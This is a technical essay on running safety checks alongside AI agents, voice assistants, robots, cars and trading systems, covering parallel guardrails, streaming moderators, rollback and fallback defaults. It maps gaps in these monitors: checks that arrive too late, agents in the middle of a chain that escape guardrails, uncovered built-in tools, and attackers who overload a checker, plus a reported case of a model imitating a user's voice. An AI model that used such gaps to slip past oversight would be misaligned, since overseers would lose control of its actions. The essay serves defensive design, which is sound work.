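Suppose the guardrail takes 400 ms and the model takes one second to answer. The answer is ready after one second if the two run in parallel, and after 1.4 seconds if the guardrail runs first. But if the model issues a refund after 300 ms, a parallel guardrail finishes 100 ms too late to stop it. OpenAI's page warns that the model may already have run tools (programs that act on the outside world) by the time the guardrail flags a problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to run the guardrail first when starting the main agent is too costly or risky,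 and to run it in parallel when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work.

In OpenAI's Python kit, real-time voice agents support only guardrails on the assistant's output, according to OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*. A developer who wants to screen the caller's speech must turn off automatic replies and request each reply after the check.

The output guardrails run in parallel on the transcript of the assistant's reply. By default, they run after every 100 new characters and once more on the finished transcript. If a guardrail detects a violation, the session cuts off the reply. A guardrail can also include a message telling the model why it was interrupted, so that it can correct itself. OpenAI says that speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript, so the guardrail can often stop a reply before the caller hears the unsafe part.

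### The race between checker and loudspeaker

One hundred characters of English are about 17 words, which take about 7 seconds to say. Suppose the model produces that much text in 0.5 seconds, the guardrail takes 0.3 seconds to check it, and playback starts as soon as the model starts generating. The verdict arrives after 0.8 seconds, when the caller has heard about two words.

Only those two words are at risk. If the harmful part starts at the tenth word, the guardrail has four seconds before the caller would hear it, and needs 0.8 seconds. The next hundred characters are ready after one second and checked by 1.3 seconds, but they aren't spoken until the seventh second, so the checker's lead grows as the assistant talks.

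Developers can change the interval between checks, but if checks are less frequent, more of the reply's opening is spoken before it is checked. The table is based on the same assumed speeds and a 1,000-character reply, which takes 70 seconds to say.

| When the guardrail first runs | Verdict arrives after | Words heard by then |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 characters | 0.8 s | 2 |
| After 500 characters | 2.8 s | 7 |
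| At the end of the reply | 5.3 s | 13 |

Checking after only 20 characters would bring the first verdict forward to 0.4 seconds, or one word, but that verdict would be based on a fragment of three or four words. The assistant could instead open with a fixed phrase that the developer approved in advance, such as "Let me look at that". The phrase takes about two seconds to say, so the first verdict would arrive before the assistant says anything unchecked. OpenAI suggests a similar trick to cover the time a tool takes to run.

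The session must also be able to stop the audio. Over a WebRTC browser connection, OpenAI's service clears any audio waiting to be played. Over WebSocket, the other common connection type, the developer's program has to stop playback; otherwise, the caller may keep hearing a reply that the service has already cancelled. On a telephone line, audio also reaches the caller late. OpenAI's kit includes a tracker that records how much of the audio has played, so that the conversation history contains only what the caller heard. An investigator can use the same record to see how much of a harmful reply the caller heard.

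### When the checker loses

This calculation assumes that the transcript arrives well before the audio plays. If a speech-to-speech model's transcript arrives only as fast as the assistant talks, the first 100 characters, or 17 words, take 7 seconds to accumulate, and the caller has heard them all before the guardrail starts. Developers should measure how far their model's transcript runs ahead of its audio, because this matters far more than whether the guardrail takes 0.2 or 0.3 seconds.

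The check can also finish too late to stop a very short reply. For example, a caller might ask whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the assistant might wrongly say "Yes". The word takes about 0.4 seconds to say and the check takes 0.3, so even with no other delay the caller has heard most of it. The checker also needs the question to judge the answer, and the transcript of the question may not have arrived. For subjects like this, the developer can hold the reply back until it passes the check, which adds a pause.

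A transcript also leaves out how the words sound. The same sentence can sound kind or mocking, and an assistant could say something harmless in a voice that imitates a real person. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, reported that the model had on rare occasions imitated the user's voice during testing. OpenAI added a classifier that checked the audio as the model generated it and blocked the output if the speaker didn't match the chosen preset voice. The output guardrails that developers can attach to later models such as gpt-realtime-1.5 read only the transcript, so they wouldn't detect a change of voice.

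Cutting off the audio doesn't stop a tool call that has already gone out. If the assistant issues a refund and then says so, a guardrail triggered by that sentence stops the speech but doesn't reverse the refund. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, so that it can block the refund before it is issued. A guardrail attached to a tool runs before every call to it. The developer can also require a person's approval, and the session then pauses the tool until someone decides.

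Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer wrote, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or built-in ones such as the tool that runs shell commands. Guardrails attached to an agent miss more. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last, so an agent in the middle can call a tool without triggering either.

A voice assistant should therefore use both kinds of check. It can speak while a parallel check runs, but it should wait for a blocking check to finish before it moves money. It can easily hide the wait by saying, for example, that it is processing a refund.

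### Measurements of streaming moderation

The race assumes that a checker can recognise a harmful reply from its first few sentences. Several research groups have measured this for text.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that reads a reply token by token and classifies it as safe, controversial or unsafe at each one. To train it, the team marked where the harm began in each bad reply. They had several models continue the reply from each token, then marked the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations turned out badly, provided that another model judged the text so far to be unsafe in itself. When running, the guard raises an alarm only after two bad tokens in a row, so that a single stray one doesn't trigger it.

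The researchers then asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. In about 86% of them, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence. In another 569 samples that included the model's reasoning before its answer, the guard detected the problem within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Speaking 128 tokens aloud would take about 40 seconds, though an assistant doesn't normally read out its reasoning. The researchers had removed replies on which the markers disagreed, so harder cases are probably missing. The token-by-token guard scored about two points lower than a version that reads the complete reply on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

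Whether such a guard keeps up depends on how fast the main model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, the guard's time per decision divided by the main model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on each token arrives before the next token does. In its measurements, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 ms per token and a 70-billion-parameter one took 99.2 ms. A guard that needs 36 ms per decision would keep pace with the larger model (a ratio of 0.36) and fall behind the smaller one (3.7). For a voice assistant, the better divisor is the time it takes to speak a token. At about 300 ms per token, the same guard has a ratio of 0.12 with either model.

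In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning to judge. Their guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, checks a reply sentence by sentence. A buffer holds each sentence until the guard passes it, while the main model writes the next one. The user therefore never sees a sentence that the guard has rejected.

The delay estimates come from replaying 160-token replies in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, with 36 ms for each check. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 ms per reply. With the buffer, only the final check added delay, 36 ms, as long as the main model wrote no more than 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the guard fell behind and the delay rose to about 103 ms. These figures use the guard's average time, so they exclude occasional slow checks. They also exclude the time the first sentence spends in the buffer while the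 main model finishes it.

A caller would notice the delay before that first sentence. At 80 tokens a second, a 10-token sentence takes 125 ms to write and 36 ms to check, which would fit into the 200 ms left in the voice example. At 20 tokens a second, writing it takes 500 ms, which would not fit. Once the assistant is speaking, each 10-token sentence takes about 3 seconds to say, so the next one has that long to be written and checked. Even the 500 ms reviewer could approve every sentence after the first without causing a pause. A chained assistant can do this easily because it has the text before it produces the sound.

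The SentGuard researchers compared several checkers on five collections of replies. The table averages the results over the five.

| Checker | Unsafe replies flagged within two sentences | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-reply version (8 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion parameters) | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |

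SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes mainly from two collections, one of which was built by the same researchers who built SentGuard's training data. On the other three, the difference is 3 to 7 percentage points. The measure also counts sentences from the start of the reply, so a guard that raises an alarm before anything harmful has appeared gets full credit if the reply turns harmful later. The Qwen Team's comparison with human markers is a stricter test of timing.

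A false-alarm rate of 7.4% per reply is high for a voice assistant. If the errors were independent, a caller who received 20 safe replies would have a 79% chance of hearing the assistant wrongly break off mid-sentence at least once. Ordinary calls should trigger fewer alarms than these collections, which include safe replies on sensitive subjects, but only a silent trial on real calls could confirm this.

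Some streaming guards read the main model's activations, as probes do, so they need the same access to the model. *Kelp* (2025) reports better F1 scores than Qwen3Guard-Stream on most of the public datasets tested, although Kelp's training data labeled only whole replies as safe or unsafe.

All these tests used written text. Yu and colleagues leave audio to future work and note that harmful sound can be continuous, with no sentence boundaries at which to check it.

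### An observer that corrects the next turn

Some checks need the whole conversation and a more capable model than the one that is talking. *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, a guide from LiveKit, which sells software for voice assistants, describes a design for these checks. In its example, a support line for a ride-hailing service, a small, fast model (GPT-4.1 mini) talks to the caller while a larger one (GPT-4.1) reads along.

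Each time the caller finishes speaking, the observer checks the caller's last ten turns for five problems, such as physical danger, threats or attempted fraud. If it finds one, the program adds an instruction to the text the talking model works from, and the model acts on it when it next replies. For a caller in danger, the instruction is to alert the safety team at once and keep the caller on the line.

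The correction therefore comes at least one reply late unless the observer finishes before the talking model starts its answer. Suppose a caller says that the driver has locked the doors. The assistant answers for 8 seconds without the observer's instruction, the caller speaks for another 5, and the assistant alerts the safety team only after that. This 13-second delay is harmless in a fare dispute, but when the doors are locked, the observer's program should call the safety team itself instead of waiting for the assistant's next turn.

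LiveKit's design limits how far a slow observer can fall behind. The program runs only one evaluation at a time, and if the caller speaks again meanwhile, it schedules a single follow-up that covers everything new. A turn therefore waits for at most two evaluations. If the program queued a separate evaluation for every turn, a talkative caller could leave the observer steadily further behind.

The example has other limits. The observer reads only the caller's words, so it won't detect dangerous advice from the assistant. The program adds each type of instruction only once per call, which keeps the text short but means that a second emergency produces no new instruction. If an evaluation fails, the program logs the failure and the conversation continues. Even when the program adds an instruction, the talking model may not follow it. LiveKit gives no figures for how often the observer is right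 or how long it takes.

### Slow monitors for robots

Robots can use the same division of labour. Sentinel, a monitor that Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), runs a fast check and a slow one in parallel while the robot works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains why one check isn't enough. An erratic robot may hit something within moments. A robot that has stalled or is smoothly doing the wrong thing usually leaves more time, but recognising the problem requires an understanding of the task.

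The fast check uses the overlap between action chunks. A robot that plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and then plans again has two plans for the same 8 movements. If it is working normally, the plans should agree. A single pair of plans can differ even when nothing is wrong, since a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, so the check generates many plans each time and measures how much the two sets differ overall. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of known successful runs stayed below it.

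For the slow check, the monitor sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time allowed. The model judges whether the robot is still on course. At the time of the experiments, GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, and the robot kept working in the meantime.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on 10 failed and 10 successful runs of a real robot that had to push a chair under a table.

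| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With only 10 failures, a check that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of about a quarter. The simulated tests show more clearly why the combination helps. In runs where the robot mostly failed by stalling or drifting, the overlap check alone caught 44% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In another simulated task, closing a box, the failures were mostly erratic, and the overlap check caught 99% of them while GPT-4o caught 77%. GPT-4o needed the video for this. Given only a single image, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

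The alarm times probably don't include the wait for GPT-4o's answer, because its average alarm in the chair test came at 12.9 seconds and GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds to reply. If the alarm time is that of the last image in the video, the robot would have received the verdict at around 27 seconds.

How much this delay matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A stalled robot loses 14 seconds, while a robot pushing a chair in the wrong direction at 0.2 m/s moves it another 2.8 metres. The newer monitor Robometer took 550 ms per check, during which the chair would move only 11 cm. As with the progress probe, though, a faster check doesn't make a failure visible any sooner.

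Sentinel can also miss dangers that fit neither of its categories. If the arm reaches smoothly for a cup while someone's hand is in the way, the successive plans agree, so the overlap check raises no alarm. The vision-language model would answer long after the arm had hit the hand, so only the fast sensor check could stop the arm in time.

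## Acting first and undoing the action if the check fails

A parallel check lets some harm through before it can stop the system. A system that can hold back or reverse its results can work without waiting for the check and still prevent much of that harm. Processors and databases have worked this way for decades.

When a processor reaches a branch in a program, it often can't yet determine which path the program will take. In speculative execution, it predicts the path, starts on the instructions that would follow, and keeps the results in temporary storage. It makes the results permanent if the prediction was right, and otherwise discards them and takes the other branch. Similarly, when a database moves money between two accounts, it treats both changes as provisional until the whole transfer has succeeded, and restores the old balances if any step fails.

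Making provisional results permanent is called committing them. The commit point is the moment after which the system can no longer undo an action's effects.

### Overlapping the work and the check

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, takes 400 ms to prepare a refund, and a safety check on the request takes 300 ms. Running them one after the other takes 700 ms, while running them together takes 400 ms, provided that nothing leaves the system until both have finished. Running them together saves the shorter of the two times, so it helps little when the check takes far longer than the preparation.

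This overlap is possible only if the check can start from the request. A check on the finished refund form has to wait until the form exists. The agent can still save time by starting its next task while that check runs.

*Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, 2008) applied this idea to security checks on ordinary programs. Its system, Speck, lets a program run on one processor core without checks. Every 25 to 50 ms, Speck starts a copy on another core, which repeats the same stretch of work with the check on. Speck holds output to the screen or network in a buffer until the checks pass. If a check fails, Speck ends the program and uses logs to reverse the program's changes to files and other programs. When Speck can neither reverse an action nor hold it back, the program has to wait for the checks to pass.

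On an eight-core computer, programs ran 7.5 times as fast when a check for sensitive data ran in parallel as when they had to wait for it. Running a check that tracks untrusted input in parallel made programs twice as fast. Both speedups are relative to programs that wait for the check, not to unchecked programs, and the parallel checks use the other cores.

Speck also records the program's inputs and replays them to the copies, because a copy that received different data might miss the attack. AI agents need similar care because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The check must examine the action the agent prepared, not one generated by running the model again.

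A separate program can enforce the order of checking and acting. *SafePar* (2026), a paper on monitoring parallel software services, gives the example of an agent that carries out several steps at once. The rule in this example requires a call to the safety check before every call that runs an action. The program must also block the action if the check fails.

### Three kinds of undo

The easiest way to undo an action is to discard work that had no outside effect, such as a refund form filled in but never submitted. But even discarded work can leave traces. *MuonTrap* (2019) addresses attacks in which a processor's speculative work leaks secret data through side channels, which are unintended routes for information. An agent could cause a simpler leak by searching for a patient's name on a public website while the check is still running. Even if the agent then discards the search results,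 the website has already received the name.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback among six ways to intervene in an agent's work, along with pausing the agent, asking a person, reducing the agent's permissions, changing the action and postponing it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that saves the existing state before a destructive action, so that the system can restore it if validation fails. However, restoring a deleted file doesn't help a program that already failed because the file was missing.

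Compensation leaves the original effect in place and offsets it with a second action. A shop that charges a customer twice can refund one payment. But if the double charge emptied the customer's account and a rent payment then failed, the refund doesn't reverse the late fee.

### When acting first is worth the risk

Acting before the verdict is worthwhile if

value of the time saved > r·U + b·H

Here r is the chance that the check rejects the action, and U is the loss from undoing the action and starting again. b is the chance that the action is bad and the check catches it, and H is the harm that remains after the undo. False alarms make r larger than b. Bad actions that the check misses don't appear in the rule because they do the same harm whether or not the system waits.

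Suppose an agent updates customer records while an employee paid $12 an hour waits. A 300 ms check before each update then costs 0.1 cents of the employee's time. The check rejects 2% of updates, and a quarter of the rejected updates are wrong, so r is 2% and b is 0.5%. Restoring a record costs 1 cent, and each wrong update causes an average of 2 cents of harm because someone might use the record before it is restored. The right-hand side is 0.02 × 1 + 0.005 × 2 = 0.03 cents, which is less than the 0.1 cents lost by waiting, so the agent should act first.

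Now suppose the agent emails documents to people outside the company, with the same check and error rates, and a document sent to the wrong person does $500 of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.005 × $500 = $2.50 per email, or 2,500 times the value of the time saved. Even if only one email in 100,000 went to the wrong person, the expected harm would be 0.5 cents per email, five times the value of the time saved, so the agent should still wait.

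If the system holds back every outside effect until the check passes, H is zero and U is mostly wasted computing, so working ahead is nearly always worthwhile. The decision is harder when the action takes effect before the check finishes.

The rule has three weaknesses in those cases. If a single bad action could kill someone or bankrupt the firm, a small estimate of b is a poor reason to go ahead, because even a long run without a bad action doesn't rule out a rare one. It seems safer to set a maximum for H and always wait for the check when H exceeds it. An attacker can also choose the moment and the action, which makes an average value of b meaningless. Finally, U grows if later actions build on the first. An agent that acts every 50 ms may have to undo six actions when a 300 ms check fails.

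### Guessing an agent's next step

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, October 2025) uses speculative execution to make agents faster. While a slow, capable model or an outside service works on the current step, a fast model guesses the answer, and the system uses the guess to start the next step. When the real answer arrives, the system keeps the work it started early if the guess was right and discards it if not.

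| Task | What the fast model guessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The opponent's move, with three guesses | 54.7% of moves guessed, 19.5% less time |
| Online shop support | The customer's request and the software calls it would need | 22% to 38% of calls correct |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | The search results, and so the next search | Up to 46% of searches correct with three guesses |
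| Tuning an operating system | A better setting, applied at once | 95th-percentile delay of 37.9 ms, compared with 54.0 ms for the slow model alone |

The chess figures are averages over five runs of 30 moves each. For the shop and the searches, Ye and colleagues measured how often the guesses were right, not how much time they saved.

This method can save at most half the time, even with perfect guesses, because a step that uses a correct guess doesn't start a new guess. If guessing takes no time and succeeds with probability p, the fraction of time saved over a long task is p/(1 + p). The guessing accuracy in chess would allow a saving of about 35%. The actual saving was smaller because guessing takes time and because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little analysis.

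More guesses raise the chance that one is correct, but each one costs money. Ye and colleagues show that another guess is worth making only if the increase in that chance, multiplied by the value of a correct guess, exceeds its cost. Suppose a correct guess is worth 10 cents and a second guess would raise the chance of having one from 40% to 46%. The second guess is then worth 0.6 cents, so the system should skip it if it costs more.

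Ye and colleagues restrict the method to cases in which the system can reverse a wrong guess by working on a copy, restoring a saved state, or making a repair such as a refund or replacement. They warn against naive speculation on actions such as deleting records and placing orders. Under the decision rule above, refunds need more caution than copies because some harm may remain after a refund.

The method tests only whether the fast model guessed the slow model's answer, so it doesn't check that the resulting action is safe. If the slow model chooses something harmful and the fast model guesses it, the harm happens sooner. A designer who wants protection has to add a safety verdict as a second condition for committing.

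The operating-system test comes closest to acting without permission. The fast model changed a setting every second, and the slow model overwrote it every 10 to 15 seconds. Overwriting a bad setting did not recover the time programs had already lost, but this was acceptable because the only harm was a slower computer.

### Verdicts that go out of date

Provisional work can become outdated before the system commits it. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in coding agents, which can spend minutes waiting for tests and other tools. One model predicts the agent's next tool calls. The system runs each in a private copy of the files and commits the results in the order the agent asks for them.

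Before committing a result, the system checks that the agent actually requested the action, that the files the action read haven't changed, that the recorded output is valid, and that the changes can still be applied. If any check fails, it discards the copy and runs the call again. The system doesn't run calls ahead of time if their effects are irreversible or if it can't trace them.

Agents worked 1.31 times as fast on 100 software-repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. In 4,010 audited cases, the system never accepted a result it should have rejected. By the 3/N rule, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be about 0.07%, or higher if the cases weren't independent. As with Speculative Actions, these tests protect against wrong guesses and outdated results, but not against an agent that asks for something harmful.

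A safety verdict can become outdated in the same way. Suppose two agents share a budget of $1,000 and each prepares an $800 payment. Both checks read the same balance and pass, but the payments together exceed the budget by $600. The system has to check the balance again at the commit point and prevent any other payment from changing it until the commit is complete.

The strictest remedy is to reject provisional work if anything has changed. *AOSpec* (2026) reuses a result only if the action and the environment in which it started both match. This is quick to test, but it discards some good work. For example, it would reject an $800 payment because the balance had fallen from $1,000 to $990, even though the payment was still within the budget. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes a more selective system, ATR, which distinguishes a change that only affects the version from one that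 conflicts with the decision. This keeps more work, but the designer must know which facts each decision depends on.

### Trying an action on a copy of the world

A check can also undo an action that was only simulated. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a headcount plan that only the personnel department and managers may see. Neither the file's name nor the request reveals this, so the agent shares all three.

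Wu and Gong's checker, Sentinel (unrelated to the robot monitor of the same name), keeps a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with the restrictions on each. When the agent proposes to share the folder, Sentinel

1. translates the request into changes to the map, here three links from files to the engineer;
2. makes a provisional copy of the map and adds the links;
3. tests seven rules on the copy, such as whether each recipient may see each file;
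4. allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to clarify, and discards the copy.

Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. If the agent reads an internal financial report and then tries to email an outside partner, the copy includes a link from the report to the partner, and Sentinel blocks the email. Checking the two actions separately could miss that link.

Five language models each worked through 120 invented cases. In the half designed to lead to a violation, they broke the policy 95% of the time. Adding general rules to their instructions reduced this to 41%, but the models still lacked information about which documents and people the rules applied to. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the completed runs correctly and missed 37 of 304 violations. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures classified 68.8% of the runs correctly.

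The check took less than 1 ms on a map with about 100 entries. That is fast enough for an office agent to wait for the result instead of acting first.

The accuracy depends on the map, which was complete in this test. In a real company, someone has to keep the map up to date, for example by recording that the headcount plan is temporarily in the wrong folder. Wu and Gong also applied Sentinel to finished runs, so the test doesn't show what the agents would have done after a block. For a robot, the equivalent of the map is a simulator, which can predict an arm's movement more reliably than the flow of a spilled liquid.

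### What a restore leaves behind

Restoring an agent's saved state can create new errors if the outside world has changed since the save. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, obtains approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the saved state to compare supplier L.

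The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may ask for a second approval, or order from L while the payment to R is still going through. Restoring the state can't cancel an authorisation or recall a request the agent has already sent.

Zheng and colleagues therefore keep a separate record that the agent can't change. It contains the task's required results, earlier authorisations, the progress of each call and the rules in force. It also records which calls refer to the same real action. If the restored agent asks to approve the purchase again, the system recognises the request and reuses the first approval.

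Before a restore takes effect, the algorithm lists every way to finish the task without breaking policy and removes any that could make a required result impossible. The system then allows only the ways that remain. If none remain, it refuses the restore and gives a proof that no safe continuation exists.

Two plans can each be permitted and still conflict, so checking them separately isn't enough. Suppose an agent releasing software must keep two plans open. Under the normal plan, it gets approval before the release. Under the emergency plan, it releases first and files a report afterwards. The agent can't take the first step, because releasing now rules out the normal plan and blocking the release until approval rules out the emergency plan.

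Zheng and colleagues support the method with computer-checked proofs and 19 tests, which are good evidence for its logic but little evidence of how often real agents would need it. The method also assumes that the operator can list the possible calls and results in advance. An operator who can't do that can still use part of the method by keeping a log of outside actions that restores don't erase, and checking the log before repeating any action.

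### Cancelling trades

A trading firm can calculate an order and check it at the same time, holding the order back until both are finished. Once the exchange has matched the order, the other party to the trade may resell the shares or make further trades that depend on them, so reversing the first trade could cause that party a loss.

US exchanges therefore cancel trades only if they are "clearly erroneous", which depends mainly on how far the trade price was from the market price. After the brief crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled only those trades made during it at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash prices. An order in the Federal Register (2010) criticised the process as not clear and transparent enough, and exchanges adopted clearer rules that September.

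Those rules were in force when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012. According to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, all smaller stocks with wide price swings. Harley-Davidson had fallen 12% within minutes and Abercrombie & Fitch had risen 9%, but trades in both stood. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said clear rules on which trades exchanges could break had given the market certainty.

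Knight had to compensate for the rest by selling the shares it had bought by accident. It first estimated its loss at $440 million (Popper, 2012), about 7% of the value of the positions it was left with. Only part of that loss came from reversing the trades, since the router had also made them at bad prices. But a firm that counts on reversing a mistake should assume that the market will have moved against it, partly because of the mistake itself.

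### Correcting speech and retracing a robot's path

A voice assistant can prepare a reply, and even generate the audio, while a check is running. If the check fails, it can discard both without the caller noticing. The commit point comes when the caller hears the words.

Once a caller has heard a voice assistant's mistake, the assistant can only compensate for it. If it gave the wrong opening hours, a correction in the next sentence repairs nearly all the damage. If it gave the wrong dose of a medicine, a correction helps only if the caller is still listening and hasn't taken it. If it read out another customer's address, no correction can make the caller forget it. Cutting off the speech only limits how much more the caller hears. The assistant can therefore start speaking most answers before the check finishes, but it should hold back private data and instructions that a caller might follow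 at once.

A robot arm can often undo a movement by retracing its path. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs alongside a robot model and can trigger a return to an earlier state. The monitor tracks the outlines of objects in the camera image and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. It learns from successful demonstrations how likely each combination of robot position and object movement is during a given task, and it gives less likely combinations a higher alarm score. Zhou and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of a further set of successful demonstrations exceed it.

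The monitor detected problems within 100 ms on a consumer graphics card. In one trial, a robot running π0 had to put a ball in an open drawer. When a researcher moved the ball from the gripper to the table, the monitor raised an alarm and started a homing procedure, which moves the arm back towards its starting position. Once the alarm score had fallen, π0 resumed the task. Without the monitor, π0 kept moving towards the drawer with an empty gripper.

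In another trial, the drawer closed partway through the task. Returning the arm to its starting position wouldn't have reopened it, so the monitor paused the robot and called for a new plan from a person or a language model. The robot then opened the drawer and completed the task.

On simulated faults, the monitor had an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5 given one image a second. The difference was largest when the arm moved a book towards the wrong compartment. The monitor scored 0.97 on this fault, and GPT-5 scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. The real-robot demonstrations show that a fast alarm can trigger a recovery, but they don't measure how often the recovery works.

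An unusual movement isn't necessarily dangerous. Homing returns the arm to its starting position but doesn't undo effects such as spilled coffee or a broken glass, and it can cause more harm. If the arm is holding a tilted coffee pot, going straight back spreads the spill, so it has to set the pot upright first. Someone may also have reached into the space the arm came from, so the return path needs its own collision check.

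The check still needs to be fast, because mistakes can build on one another. Li and colleagues warn that a single perception error can cascade through a long series of robot actions. A robot arm that grasps the wrong bottle can put it back if the alarm comes before it pours. Pouring can't be cleanly undone, so a blocking check belongs just before that step.

### A moving car

A moving car can undo almost none of its actions. At 30 m/s, it travels 9 m during a 300 ms check, and it can't return to where it was. Even if it brakes back to its earlier speed, the gaps around it have changed. The car's computer can discard a plan before the car starts to follow it, but after that it can only replace the plan with a new one.

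A car can undo the start of some manoeuvres, such as a gradual lane change, but a swerve to avoid an obstacle leaves no margin for this. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 85 cm on each side. If it starts a lane change by drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s, it moves 15 cm during a 300 ms check. It is still well inside its lane and can steer back if the check fails. It reaches the line, which is the commit point, about 1.7 seconds after the start.

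A car can also usually begin braking gently before the verdict. If the alarm is false, the car speeds up again and has lost a second or two. If the car keeps its speed while it waits and the alarm is real, it can't recover the distance it covered. Even light braking has some risk when another car is close behind, so the designer has to include that risk in H.

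## Deciding what happens when a check fails or comes too late

Every check needs a default response for when it rejects an action, misses its deadline, or breaks down. After a rejection, the system can often try a different action. When the check misses its deadline, the system has no new information about the action. If the check has broken down, waiting for its next result is pointless.

A system has a default for failed or late checks even if its designer didn't choose one. The defaults in Pre-VLA and LiteLLM both let the action through. Pre-VLA, a robot validator, carries out the least bad of five rejected action chunks, and LiteLLM's voice program starts even when it can't load a checker.

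### Letting the action through or blocking it

Engineers call a check fail-open if the action goes ahead when no verdict arrives, and fail-closed if it doesn't. Blocking an action can also do harm. Suppose a trading firm buys $10 million of shares and immediately sends an order to sell index futures, to protect itself against a fall in the market. The check on the futures order times out, and the system blocks the order. If the market falls 1% before anyone notices, the firm loses about $100,000.

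Letting the order through is also dangerous, because it might be one of many duplicates from a faulty router. For the limits that Rule 15c3-5 requires, a US broker must block the order. The firm can instead prepare a second route to the exchange that has its own working copy of the limits and accepts only orders that reduce the firm's risk.

A car on a motorway has a similar problem when no verdict arrives on its next plan. If it stops in its lane, traffic may hit it from behind at 108 km/h, and if it follows the unchecked plan, it may hit something itself. The car is usually better off following the last plan the checker approved, while that plan remains valid.

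For modest harms, the designer can compare the expected costs. Letting the action through is better if

q·H < B

where q is the chance that an action with a late verdict is bad, H is the harm a bad action does, and B is the cost of blocking. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a warehouse robot's movements is bad, a bad one costs $5,000 on average, and a stop costs $5. The expected harm of going ahead seems to be only 50 cents. But checks tend to run late in crowded scenes, where more movements are bad. If 1 in 100 of the movements with late verdicts is bad, the expected harm is $50, and the robot should stop. An attacker who can overload the checker can push q higher still.

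The table gives reasonable starting points for the four settings.

| Setting | Check rejects the action | No answer in time | Checker has broken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Generate another movement | Slow down while finishing the approved commands, then hold still | Stop until a person restarts it |
| Car | Generate another plan, or brake | Follow the last approved plan | Pull over if that is safe, otherwise stop |
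| Trading | Block the order and alert staff | Block the order | Cancel open orders and halt the algorithm |
| Voice assistant | Give a different reply | Play an approved filler phrase | Transfer the caller to a person |

### Watchdog timers

A crashed checker can't report its own failure, so designers add a watchdog timer, a separate counter that starts the fallback if the checker stops sending it signals.

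1. The counter starts at a set value, such as 90 ms, and counts down.
2. Each time the checker completes a check, it sends a signal that sets the counter back to 90 ms.
3. If the checker crashes or falls too far behind, the counter reaches zero.
4. The watchdog then triggers the fallback directly, without going through the checker.
5. The fallback stays in force until the checker passes a self-test or a person restarts the machine.

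The watchdog needs its own clock and preferably its own chip, because whatever freezes the checker could also freeze a timer on the same processor. The checker must send the signal only after it completes a check. If a background task sends it every 20 ms instead, the signals will continue after the check has hung.

A watchdog detects only a checker that fails to respond on time, so it can miss one that is working from a frozen camera image and still approving every command on schedule. To find such faults, the designer can have the system occasionally give the checker a test input that contains a known hazard, and start the fallback if the checker approves it.

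### Leaving enough time for the fallback

A fallback helps only if it finishes before the harm occurs:

detection + decision + fallback manoeuvre < time until the hazard

The fault-tolerant time interval expresses the same condition for cars. In the earlier example of a person walking towards a robot arm, sensing and stopping left 100 ms. If switching to the stop routine takes 10 ms of that, the watchdog can wait at most 90 ms for a signal.

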